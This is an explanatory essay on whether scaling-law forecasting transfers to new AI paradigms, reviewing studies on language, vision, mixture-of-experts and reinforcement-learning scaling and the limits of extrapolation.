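# Can scaling-law forecasting be carried over to new AI paradigms?

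## Scaling-law forecasting and the question of transfer

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI system's performance to the resources used to build or run it. The best-known ones describe language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Researchers score the predictions with a number called the loss, which falls as they improve. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss fell along smooth curves as they added training text, computation or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Laboratories have since used such curves to forecast how a very expensive model will perform before training it.

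Scaling-law curves come from measurements. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they lacked a solid theoretical understanding of the curves, which made it hard to tell when to trust them. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. AI developers sometimes change how they build their systems, and a formula that held locally may no longer hold after such a change. It is less settled whether the forecasting method itself would still work.

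### The formula

With computation on the horizontal axis, the usual form is

L(C) = E + aC^(-b)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. E is the asymptote, the level at which the curve flattens out. For a language model, it reflects the unpredictability of text itself, which no amount of compute removes. The constants a and b are fitted to the data; a sets the height of the curve and b sets how steeply it falls. The excess loss, L - E, equals aC^(-b). Multiplying the compute by ten always multiplies the excess loss by 10^(-b), so a plot of excess loss against compute is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

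The exponent b tends to be small. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted a version without E, estimated it at about 0.05 for compute. At that value, halving the loss takes about a million times more compute, as *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, explains. But omitting E can make the exponent look less than half its true size, as Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov showed in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026).

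### Why laboratories forecast, and how

OpenAI explained in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that extensive tuning is too expensive for a model as large as GPT-4. Engineers instead tune small models and use a fitted curve to extrapolate the results to the large one. The same curve helps them divide a budget between parameters and data. OpenAI also gave a safety reason for forecasting, which is that developers can make better decisions about alignment and deployment if they have some idea of a model's capabilities before training it.

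The first of the procedure's five steps is to choose a scale variable, meaning the resource on the horizontal axis, and a performance metric for the vertical axis. For language models, the scale variable is nearly always some measure of size, data or compute, and the metric is nearly always loss. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling papers, found studies that used other metrics, including Elo ratings (a measure of playing strength in games) and accuracy on a particular task.

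The next step is to do small training runs, which use far less compute than the run being forecast. These are hard to get right because small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that engineers fix before training starts. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of hyperparameters they tried at each size. They could not recover a scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations. With 64 they found one that extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A search of this size is practical because the smallest of these models trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor. But a team that ran only a dozen quick trials of a new kind of system might well conclude that it does not scale at all.

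The third step is to fit the curve by finding the values of E, a and b that bring it closest to the measured points. Researchers disagree about the best way to do this and about the formula itself. The fourth is to extend the curve to the planned run. The extrapolation ratio is the compute of that run divided by the compute of the largest run in the fit. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how large this ratio can be before the forecast goes wrong.

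The last step is an out-of-sample test, in which developers train the large model and compare its loss with the forecast. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It made the forecast shortly after the large run started, without looking at partial results, and the fitted law proved highly accurate. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card for one of an openly published family of language models, reports a more recent test. The developers registered their forecast in advance, and it came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 10²³ FLOP run, a 300-fold extrapolation.

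Each forecast covered a single family of models. OpenAI trained its small models with the same methodology as GPT-4, and Marin predicted large Delphi models from small ones. Researchers typically hold everything except scale constant when they fit a scaling law, including the architecture (the design of the network) and the training data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) adds that the law's coefficients, and even the form of its equation, may depend on the architecture.

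### An invented example with two paradigms

From here on, a paradigm means a way of building AI systems distinct enough that curves fitted to the previous way no longer apply. Suppose laboratories have been building paradigm A for years, and somebody then proposes paradigm B. Both learn from the same text, so they share the floor E. Researchers make three small runs of each. The numbers below are invented, and the last three rows continue the pattern of the first three.

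| Compute (FLOP) | Excess loss, A | Excess loss, B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.00 | 1.50 | measured |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.80 | 1.05 | measured |
| 10²⁰ | 0.64 | 0.735 | measured |
| 10²¹ | 0.512 | 0.515 | extrapolated |
| 10²² | 0.410 | 0.360 | extrapolated |
| 10²⁴ | 0.262 | 0.176 | extrapolated |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts A's excess loss by 20%, which makes b about 0.097. The same increase cuts B's excess loss by 30%, which makes b about 0.155. At 10²⁰ FLOP, B is still worse than A, and a laboratory that compared them only at that scale would probably drop B. The extended lines cross just above 10²¹ FLOP. To match B's performance at 10²⁴ FLOP, A would need about 60 times as much compute.

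A forecaster could not work out B's column from A's. One who made a single run of B, at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and used A's slope would wrongly predict that B has 50% more excess loss than A at every scale and never overtakes it. This is curve transfer, which means using a curve fitted to an old paradigm to predict a new one. Method transfer means repeating the whole procedure of small runs, fitting and extrapolation inside the new paradigm. Method transfer works here, and B's three runs together use about a tenth as much compute as one run at the crossing point.

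Curve transfer fails across paradigms almost by definition, so any real disagreement must be about method transfer. The example favors the method because the points contain no noise, the floor is known, and B improves steadily from its first run. Even so, small errors can change the forecast considerably. If B's largest run had come out at 0.77 instead of 0.735, about 5% worse, a new fit would put the crossing near 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, almost four times further away.

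### LSTMs and transformers

Language modelling has already been through one such change. Before 2017, many of the strongest language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary of what came before. The transformer, introduced that year, can look back directly at every earlier token. Kaplan and colleagues trained both on the same text, with passages of the same length, and plotted loss against the number of parameters. The curves differed because the LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones. Someone who had only the LSTM curve could not have used it to predict the transformer's.

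Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, repeated the comparison with compute as the scale variable, using models of roughly 1.6 to 29 million parameters. They fitted the formula above to each family and got an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Because the exponents differ, the transformer's advantage grows as the target loss falls. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

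The same team also reverted four components of a modern transformer to early versions, and the exponent hardly moved, from 0.093 to 0.089. An old curve therefore remained a fair guide to the slope within the transformer family, but not between LSTMs and transformers. Whether the old slope still holds is a workable test for telling a new paradigm from an ordinary improvement. The exact figures are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the advances they considered, extended to 2023 levels of compute, made training 3,360 times more efficient than with an LSTM. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moved that estimate to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860.

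An old scaling curve can also make forecasters too pessimistic about a family of architectures. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) fitted new curves to the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, and to a standard transformer, using 672 training runs with models of up to 7 billion parameters. (Three of the five authors are affiliated with NXAI, the company that hosts the study's code.) The xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute across almost five orders of magnitude. Anyone who had dismissed LSTM-like designs because of the 2020 curves would have wrongly assumed that those curves carried over to the redesigned version.

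These are easy cases for method transfer. All the systems learn by predicting the next token, so the axes carried over unchanged, and the small runs took little compute. Gundlach and colleagues finished their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors. A system that searches for programs, or one that learns by acting in a simulated world, may have no comparable loss to plot.

### The optimistic argument

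Optimists can concede everything above about curve transfer. Their claim is that method transfer will give warning of a dangerous new paradigm, and it rests on six premises:

1. New paradigms scale regularly, so that there is a curve to find.
2. The regularity is visible in cheap runs.
3. Somebody measures it early.
4. The measured quantity tracks danger.
5. The result reaches those who must act on it.
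6. Enough time remains for them to act.

The following sections test these six premises in turn. The argument needs all of them, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each were 90% likely and they were independent (they are not), the chance that all six hold would be only about 53%.

The evidence for transfer is strongest for the regularity of scaling itself. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that their scaling relations would also hold for other generative tasks and perhaps beyond them, and researchers have since fitted similar laws to vision, diffusion and mixture-of-experts models. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks over random graphs, data with no power-law structure of its own, and still got clean power laws. This is evidence against the idea that regular scaling comes from a peculiarity of human language, but it is weaker evidence about systems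 that are not transformers.

Small runs are less reliable evidence. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that when a method's advantage changes with compute, researchers have to test it at many scales to measure that advantage. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones in small runs but better in large ones. Paradigm B is such a method, and three runs were enough to show it, but only because someone did all three and compared slopes instead of scores. Researchers often don't do this. Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on how LSTMs scale, although the LSTM had been a leading design for years.

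Even an accurate forecast of loss gives limited information about how dangerous a model will be. Kaplan and colleagues warned early on that smooth improvement in loss can hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. This is encouraging, but the problems involved writing short Python functions, which is not the kind of capability that worries people. Outsiders also could not do much with the result, because OpenAI plotted compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, which it did not disclose.

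The main question about timing is how soon a paradigm would reach dangerous scale, the level of resources at which it would first produce some specified dangerous capability. The lead time is the interval between a usable forecast and the point when the paradigm reaches that scale. It could be short even if the small runs look modest, because the hardware already exists. Forethought's essay on the scaling paradox ends with the possibility that someone discovers an architecture with much stronger returns to scale and runs it on data centres the industry built for the old one.

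## Scaling laws found for vision, diffusion and mixture-of-experts models

The first premise of the optimistic argument is that new paradigms scale regularly. Researchers have tried fitting curves to the results of small runs in many fields, and they have nearly always found one that fits. The exponents and the variables needed in the formula differ between fields.

### Images, speech and mathematics

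Researchers measured scaling laws before today's language models existed. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained non-transformer networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They varied the amount of training data over two to three orders of magnitude and searched for the best model at each dataset size. Error fell as a power law in all four fields. Existing theory mostly predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents were about 0.07 for word-level language models, 0.13 for translation and 0.3 for speech and images. A forecaster could have guessed that error would follow a power law but would have had to measure the exponent.

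Small runs could also be misleading. The image classifiers did no better than guessing with fewer than about 25 labelled pictures per category, and the power law began only above that level. Networks with badly chosen settings stayed at guessing level even with enough data.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers to predict the next token in sequences made from images, video, captioned pictures and computer-generated mathematics problems. The formula L(C) = E + aC^(-b) fitted the results in each field, where L is the loss, C is the compute and E is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows. The exponent b was 0.14 for video and 0.17 for mathematics, and for images it ranged from 0.19 at 8 by 8 pixels to 0.10 at 32 by 32. On the smallest images, models with about a billion parameters came so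 close to the floor that the team could observe nearly the whole curve, which it could not do for text.

Models with only about 10,000 parameters performed worse than the trend on video and larger images. On two types of probability problem, larger models overfitted and ended with a higher loss than some smaller ones. The team left those problems out of its main compute plots because they would have dominated the trend.

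Image classification needed a different formula. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained classifiers on up to 3 billion images and measured the error rate instead of a loss. A plain power law held over a little more than two orders of magnitude of compute and bent at both ends, so they fitted

error = a(C + d)^(-b) + c

The constant c is the error that remains however large the model becomes. The constant d is included because an almost untrained model can still be right some of the time, for example by always naming the most common category. The same formula also fitted results from a much smaller public dataset. But a formula with four free constants can fit many different curves, so a good fit is weaker evidence here than for a simple power law.

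Scaling laws have since become a common design tool in vision. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) used them to choose the width and depth of a vision transformer. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) found power laws in model size and compute for an image generator that predicts a picture at successively finer resolutions.

Diffusion models are further from next-token prediction. They learn by removing noise added to an image or a text during training. Researchers have found power laws relating training loss to compute here too, but the loss is not directly comparable with a next-token loss, because it is an average over many levels of noise and depends on how much weight each level gets. Scaling laws for diffusion language models also have to treat repeated data as a separate variable. Most of these models learn by filling in hidden words, and training hides different words on each pass through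 a text, so they can keep learning from repeated data for longer than an ordinary language model can. A law based only on the number of tokens processed would not distinguish a trillion fresh tokens from ten passes through a hundred billion.

### Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel versions of some layers (the experts) and a small router that sends each token to one or a few of them. It can therefore have far more total parameters than active parameters, the ones it uses on a given token. A scaling law for these models has to include both measures of size.

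Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with up to 512 experts. Writing N for the active parameters and M for the number of experts, and leaving out a correction for very small and very large M, their law is

log L = a log N + b log M + c log N log M + d

At a fixed N, the slope in log M is b + c log N. The fitted b was negative, so adding experts lowered the loss, but c was positive, so the benefit shrank as the model grew and would vanish where log N = -b/c. For the best of three routing methods, b was about -0.108 and c about 0.009, which puts this cutoff near 10¹² active parameters. The team's unrounded figure was 937 billion. For the other two methods, the cutoffs were 85 billion and 83 billion.

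Two years later another team forecast the opposite. Clark and colleagues had trained every model on 130 billion tokens, and they warned that the cutoffs would probably rise with more data. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, let the amount of data vary. They also varied the granularity G, which measures how finely the designers divide the experts. With N now standing for total parameters and D for training tokens, they fitted

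L = E + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

In this fit, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows with scale. A mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP would match a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and at 10²⁵ FLOP the multiple would exceed 40.

Both laws fitted their own data well, but the first gave a misleading forecast because the experiments had held fixed a variable that laboratories change when they build larger models. Researchers could not have detected this problem from the quality of the fit. The risk is probably greater in a new paradigm, where researchers have had less time to learn which variables matter. The second forecast is also uncertain at its far end, because 10²⁵ FLOP is more than a thousand times the compute of any mixture-of-experts run in the study.

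*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) describes dense and mixture-of-experts models with one formula in active parameters, data and number of experts, treating a dense model as the case with one expert. The formula implied that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, could beat a dense model with the same total parameters and training compute. The team trained models with 1.1 billion parameters and found that the mixture-of-experts model did perform better.

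The best test on a larger run comes from the Chinese company Ant Group. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) defined efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs. From architecture experiments using up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast a leverage above 7 at 10²² FLOP for a design that activates about 3% of its experts. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss. The dense model had about 7.2 times as many active parameters, so the leverage was at least roughly 7.2. This supports the forecast at an extrapolation ratio of about 30, though with only one pair of models.

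*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes how the company's developers later relied on this method to design a trillion-parameter model, using scaling laws from more than a thousand experiments. Checking a design in small runs took less than 1% of the compute needed for a full training run.

The finer details of mixture-of-experts scaling laws have transferred less well. Krajewski and colleagues found that increasing granularity, which means using smaller and more numerous experts, kept lowering the loss. Tian and colleagues found that the loss rose again beyond a best granularity, which stayed about the same as compute increased. The results differ partly because the papers define granularity differently, and an uneven load across the experts also shifts the optimum. But *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) found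 a best granularity of 8 for a small model and 4 for a larger one. Papers also differ on which variables to include. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses five, and none of the five earlier laws in its comparison includes more than three of them.

Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.7 in every field they tried, and called the exponents nearly universal. Tian and colleagues later got lower exponents, 0.54 for dense models and 0.51 for mixture-of-experts models. The earlier agreement across fields may have come from a training procedure that all of Henighan and colleagues' experiments shared.

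The studies also differ in how they checked their fits:

| Study | Variables in the fit | Range | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Training data | 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of data | Largest datasets strayed from the curve; more tuning closed much of the gap |
| Henighan and colleagues | Model size, compute, sometimes data | About 10⁴ to 10⁹ parameters for images | Followed the smallest images almost to the floor |
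| Zhai and colleagues | Compute | 5 million to 2 billion parameters | Applied the same form to a second dataset |
| Clark and colleagues | Active parameters, experts | Up to 200 billion total parameters | Left out one data point at a time |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Total parameters, data, granularity | 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters | Left out the best 20% of models and refitted |
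| Ludziejewski and colleagues | Active parameters, data, experts | Up to 5 billion total parameters | Trained matched models of 1.1 billion parameters |
| Tian and colleagues | Compute, share of experts active, granularity | Up to 28 billion total parameters | Trained a model well above the fitted range |

Only the last row is an out-of-sample test on a much larger run, so the evidence that these curves exist is considerably stronger than the evidence that they extrapolate.

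### Why the curves might be regular

There is no agreed explanation for why loss follows a power law. Many theories attribute it to the data, since word frequencies and some statistics of natural images also follow power laws. One theory assumes that a model has to learn many separate skills, and that the kth most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^(-(1+s)). A model that has learned the n most common skills still fails on the rest, and its total loss on those is roughly proportional to n^(-s). If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss is a power law in model size with exponent s. Another theory assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface with relatively few dimensions.

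Barkeshli and colleagues showed that a scaling law can arise without power laws in the data. In one version of their random-walk experiment, they built a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links. Each node was a token, and each training sequence was a walk that followed a random link at every step. The transformer had to learn which nodes could follow which, and with what probability. The excess loss fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.0 for model size and 0.75 for data. For data, the power-law fits had about 1/24 the squared error of the best exponential fits.

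The data still affected the slope. The exponent for model size was about 0.98 when the sequences reproduced only how often one token follows another in real text. It fell to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer and to 0.50 for text generated by a two-layer one.

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the explanation may involve optimization. Larger models reach a given loss in fewer training steps, perhaps because good solutions are easier to find. Small models often fail because training does not find a good solution, even though the model could represent one. The team adds that the power law in model size might disappear if researchers could choose the best possible training algorithm for each size.

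Which explanation is right matters a lot for whether the forecasting method carries over to new paradigms. If the regularity comes from the data, a very different learner trained on the same data might show it too. If it comes from how gradient descent (the standard procedure of adjusting parameters in small steps to reduce the loss) behaves in large networks, the results above are weak evidence about a paradigm that learns in some other way.

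### How far the induction reaches

All the systems described so far are neural networks, and nearly all use gradient descent to reduce an error averaged over very many predictions. Averaging favors smooth curves, because a model can suddenly master one kind of item while the average barely moves. The successes in translation, images, video and mixture-of-experts models are therefore not independent evidence about new paradigms.

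Mixture of experts is arguably not a new paradigm in the sense used here. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes cases in which adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants and leaves its exponents unchanged. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a model-size exponent of 0.115 with experts and 0.126 without. But Tian and colleagues found that the advantage of experts grows with compute, which implies some difference in slope, so mixture of experts is a borderline case.

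Publication bias also distorts the record, because a researcher who trains a new kind of system at five sizes and finds no clear trend has little to publish. Li and colleagues found that 45 of the 51 papers in their survey quantified a scaling law, but this is weak evidence of how often attempts succeed, because they were looking for papers about scaling. As an invented example, suppose that researchers publish every success but only one failure in ten. If 45 successes and 3 failures appear in print, there were 30 failures in all, and the true success rate is 45 out of 75, or 60%, while the published rate is 94%.

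Some selection also happens within studies. When results departed from the power law, Hestness and colleagues searched more thoroughly for good hyperparameters. That is sensible engineering, but retuning only the points that fall off the line produces a straighter line than treating every point alike. Barkeshli and colleagues report that their random-graph results depended on careful tuning and that the fitted constants were sensitive to the range of points they included.

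Published papers sometimes report partial failures. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, Čadež and Kim (2025) trained networks to estimate three physical parameters of a magnetic material from simulated images. With three architectures, the loss fell as a power law in the amount of data, with exponents mostly between 1 and 2, far steeper than in language. For the simplest architecture, the pattern broke down beyond about 29,000 images. For one of the three parameters, the loss did not follow a power law in model size. The limited precision of the computer's arithmetic probably explains some of this, since the errors had become extremely small, but it does not obviously explain why progress also slowed on the other two parameters.

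The objection from selection is serious but limited. A laboratory will tune any large system it builds, so a forecast ought to describe well-tuned systems. Hestness and colleagues report a power-law region in all their tests, across four fields and several architectures, which would be surprising if failures were common among networks of this kind. Selective fitting also cannot easily produce a forecast that proves accurate on a larger run. The developers of GPT-4 and of Ant Group's model could have chosen not to report a failed forecast, but Marin registered its Delphi forecast before the result was known.

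A fairer reference class would include every serious attempt to measure scaling in a newly proposed way of building AI, including abandoned attempts. It would count each paradigm once, regardless of how many papers covered it. Nobody seems to keep such a record. Based on the available evidence, a new architecture that learns by gradient descent on a prediction loss will very probably follow a regular scaling law once researchers have found the right variables and settings.

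There is much less evidence outside that group. Li and colleagues' survey includes some reinforcement-learning systems, which learn from rewards, and mentions a few small studies of other learners such as support vector machines, an older statistical method. For a paradigm that searches for programs or learns without gradients, the 45 published laws probably provide little more evidence than one or two independent observations would.

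## What to measure when there is no pretraining loss

Almost every curve described so far plots prediction error. Reinforcement-learning systems usually have no equivalent, so a forecaster has to choose a performance metric before fitting a curve. For the same agents, one metric can give an accurate forecast and another a very poor one.

### Why loss is convenient and reward often is not

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss depends on how much probability it gave to the correct one. The model gets partial credit on each prediction, which smooths the loss more than averaging alone would. The loss is measured on a scale from information theory that doesn't depend on anyone's scoring rules. Researchers can also compare a tiny model directly with a huge one by testing both on the same text.

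Rewards usually lack these properties. In the video game Starpilot, an agent gets 1 point for each enemy ship it destroys and 10 points for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The average score can therefore rise quickly without a matching rise in skill. Raising the bonus from 10 points to 100 would also change the shape of the reward curve, even if the agents played exactly as before.

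Some reinforcement-learning methods minimize an error during training, but that error is a poor substitute for pretraining loss. In value-based methods, a network learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The training error compares each estimate with a target that depends partly on the network's own estimates, so the target changes as the network learns. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman et al., 2025) warns that a low error on stored experience may not carry over to the situations the agent meets after it is updated. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin et al., 2025) found that larger training batches lowered a small network's error on its training data but raised it on held-out data.

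### Elo ratings in board games

In a two-player game, researchers can measure an agent by its results against other agents. The Elo system, familiar from chess, turns match results into a rating for each player. If players i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, the expected score of player i is

E_i = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j - r_i)/400))

The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives their expected scores, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so if a player's rating rises by a fixed number of points with every tenfold increase in compute, the player's underlying strength (the quantity whose ratio gives the odds of winning) follows a power law in compute.

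*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero agents to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The best agents gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, until they reached perfect play. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the time.

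Jones also varied the board size, from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Each step up in size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Curves fitted on the smaller boards accurately predicted the curves on the larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as the fit included more board sizes. This is encouraging for method transfer, since testing a new paradigm on the full problem might take too much compute, while testing it on easier versions would take much less. However, few real tasks come in such evenly graded sizes.

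In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) used the same algorithm on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In both, playing strength grew as compute to the power 0.55, or 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. That is less than half the slope in Hex, and they could not tell whether the difference came from the games or the network designs. As with images and text, the law had the same form as in Hex but a different exponent.

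They also checked whether an ordinary loss would have worked. They took Connect Four positions from random games, labelled them with a perfect solver, and measured each network's error against those labels. The error in the networks' estimates of who was winning changed little with size, first falling and then rising, while the Elo ratings climbed steadily. But this result may depend on which positions were used. In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the same researchers ranked positions by how often they came up in play, and larger networks came significantly closer to the solver's values.

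Elo has problems of its own. It assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A will tend to beat C, which is false in a game like rock-paper-scissors. Ratings also stop rising when agents approach perfect play. Neumann and Gros found another problem in Checkers and in Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits. Ratings rose steadily with network size and then fell abruptly for the largest networks. Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the limit of perfect play does not explain the fall.

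Neumann and Gros first suspected the Oware network's input format. Their later explanation is that these games have relatively few possible endings, so the same late positions turn up very often in training. The larger networks got better at those positions and worse at the early ones, which matter more for winning. The Elo curve for small and medium networks alone would have given no warning of this.

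### Intrinsic performance

Single-player games have no opponents to rate an agent against, so Hilton and colleagues measured performance in compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute needed to train a model in the same family to the same average score. For example, if training a model to average 12 points in some game takes at least 10¹⁵ FLOP, every agent in the family that averages 12 points has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵ FLOP, including one trained with ten times as much.

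This removes the irregularities of the scoring system. Hilton and colleagues tested it on three simple video games, a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a task of labelling handwritten digits. In all of them, after an early stretch of training that they left out, the results fitted

I^(-β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps the agent takes in its environment, and the other symbols are positive constants. The formula is useful for planning, because it gives the best model size for a given budget. The constants differ widely between tasks. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit task.

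But intrinsic performance cannot forecast how well an agent will score on a task. By definition, the best agent that 10¹⁸ FLOP can produce has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁸, and nobody can convert that into a score without training the agent. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot extrapolate to unseen levels of performance unless the task also has what they call a natural performance metric, one that happens to scale smoothly.

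They found such metrics for two of their tasks. In CoinRun, the agent either collects a coin or fails, and each tenfold increase in compute cut the ratio of failures to successes by about 60% in the easy version and 67% in the hard one. In Dota 2, a rating similar to Elo worked except at the highest levels of play.

### A forecast that worked with Elo and failed with reward

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended Elo to single-player games in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They trained agents on Starpilot and on Craftax, a more complicated game of fighting and exploration. The agents used an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates future reward.

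The team set aside 1,024 game levels for evaluation, and every agent played all of them. They treated each level as a match between each pair of agents. The agent with the higher score won, and a tie counted as half a win for each. They then fitted Elo ratings to the win rates, with the rating of an agent that acts at random set to zero. As an invented example, if agent A scores higher than agent B on 600 levels, lower on 300 and the same on 124, A's win rate is 64.6% and its rating should be about 105 points higher.

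Only the order of the two scores on each level affects the Elo rating. If the designers of Starpilot squared every score, the averages would change considerably but the Elo ratings would stay the same. The drawback is that an agent that wins every level by one point gets the same rating as one that wins every level by a thousand.

Before forecasting performance, Zheng and colleagues fitted power laws for the best learning rate and batch size. At each small budget, they tried 49 combinations of the two on four model sizes. When they fitted the laws on budgets up to 10¹⁶ FLOP, the predicted settings for 10¹⁷ FLOP scored within about 2% of the best settings they found. They then trained a range of model sizes at five budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, ten times each, and estimated the best achievable Elo at each budget. A straight line through these estimates rose by 241 Elo points per tenfold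 increase in compute for Starpilot and 224 for Craftax. They extended the lines to 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, extrapolation ratios of 10 and 100.

| Game | Compute (FLOP) | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo | Win-rate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10¹⁸ | 1151.5 | 1110.7 | +5.84% |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2043.0 | 2087.5 | -6.37% |
| Starpilot | 10¹⁹ | 1392.5 | 1312.3 | +11.34% |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2266.8 | 2185.9 | +11.44% |

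The last column gives the error in percentage points. A Starpilot agent with the forecast rating for 10¹⁹ FLOP would beat the agent the team actually trained about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a perfect forecast.

Mean episode return, the average score that reinforcement-learning researchers normally report, did much worse than Elo. For Starpilot, a straight line fitted the small runs well but extrapolated poorly. For Craftax, it did not fit even the small runs, and the error at 10¹⁸ FLOP was huge. The comparison somewhat favors Elo, because the team tried only a straight line for mean return. Researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning often fit an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to success rates, and a similar curve might have done better here.

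The Elo forecasts are good evidence that the method transfers, since they held up reasonably well on much larger runs. But both forecasts were about 80 points too high at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a sizable error when the fitted lines imply a gain of only 220 to 240 points per tenfold increase in compute. Between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Craftax agents of the recommended size gained about 123 points, a little over half of what the line implied. The true curve may have been flattening, or the recommended model size or settings may no longer have been the best ones. The second explanation is hard to rule out because the team trained only one model size at that scale. The large Craftax run still reached 54.0% on the benchmark, against a previous best of 20.6%.

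Elo also does not directly describe what an agent can do. Zheng and colleagues note that a rating is relative to the group of agents being compared and has no fixed meaning in terms of the task. We cannot tell from a forecast of 2,267 points for Craftax how many enemies the agent will defeat or how far into the dungeon it will get.

### A smaller model that briefly beat a larger one

The smooth Elo line for Craftax begins just above a compute range where scaling was irregular. Zheng and colleagues compared two model sizes at low budgets. The larger model did better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, the smaller at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger again at 10¹⁵. Runs at only the first two budgets would have suggested that the best model size shrinks as compute grows.

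They conjecture that the agents were switching from one skill to another. On most levels of Craftax, an agent has to defeat eight enemies to open the door to the next level. On the first level the door is always open, but it is in the middle of a mountain and hard to reach. Agents learn to fight first. When they later learn to reach the door, they stop fighting, because the dungeon beyond it is more rewarding. They can then reuse the network capacity that had gone into fighting, so a larger network has less of an advantage. The smaller network also gets more practice for the same compute, because each of its steps uses less.

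The agents' achievements during training fit this account. At 10¹⁴ FLOP they rarely entered the dungeon, and at 3 × 10¹⁴ they entered it but avoided fights. Researchers use the term ray interference for this kind of problem, in which one source of reward drowns out the learning signal from another. It depends on both the game and the training method, so it might not occur with a different algorithm.

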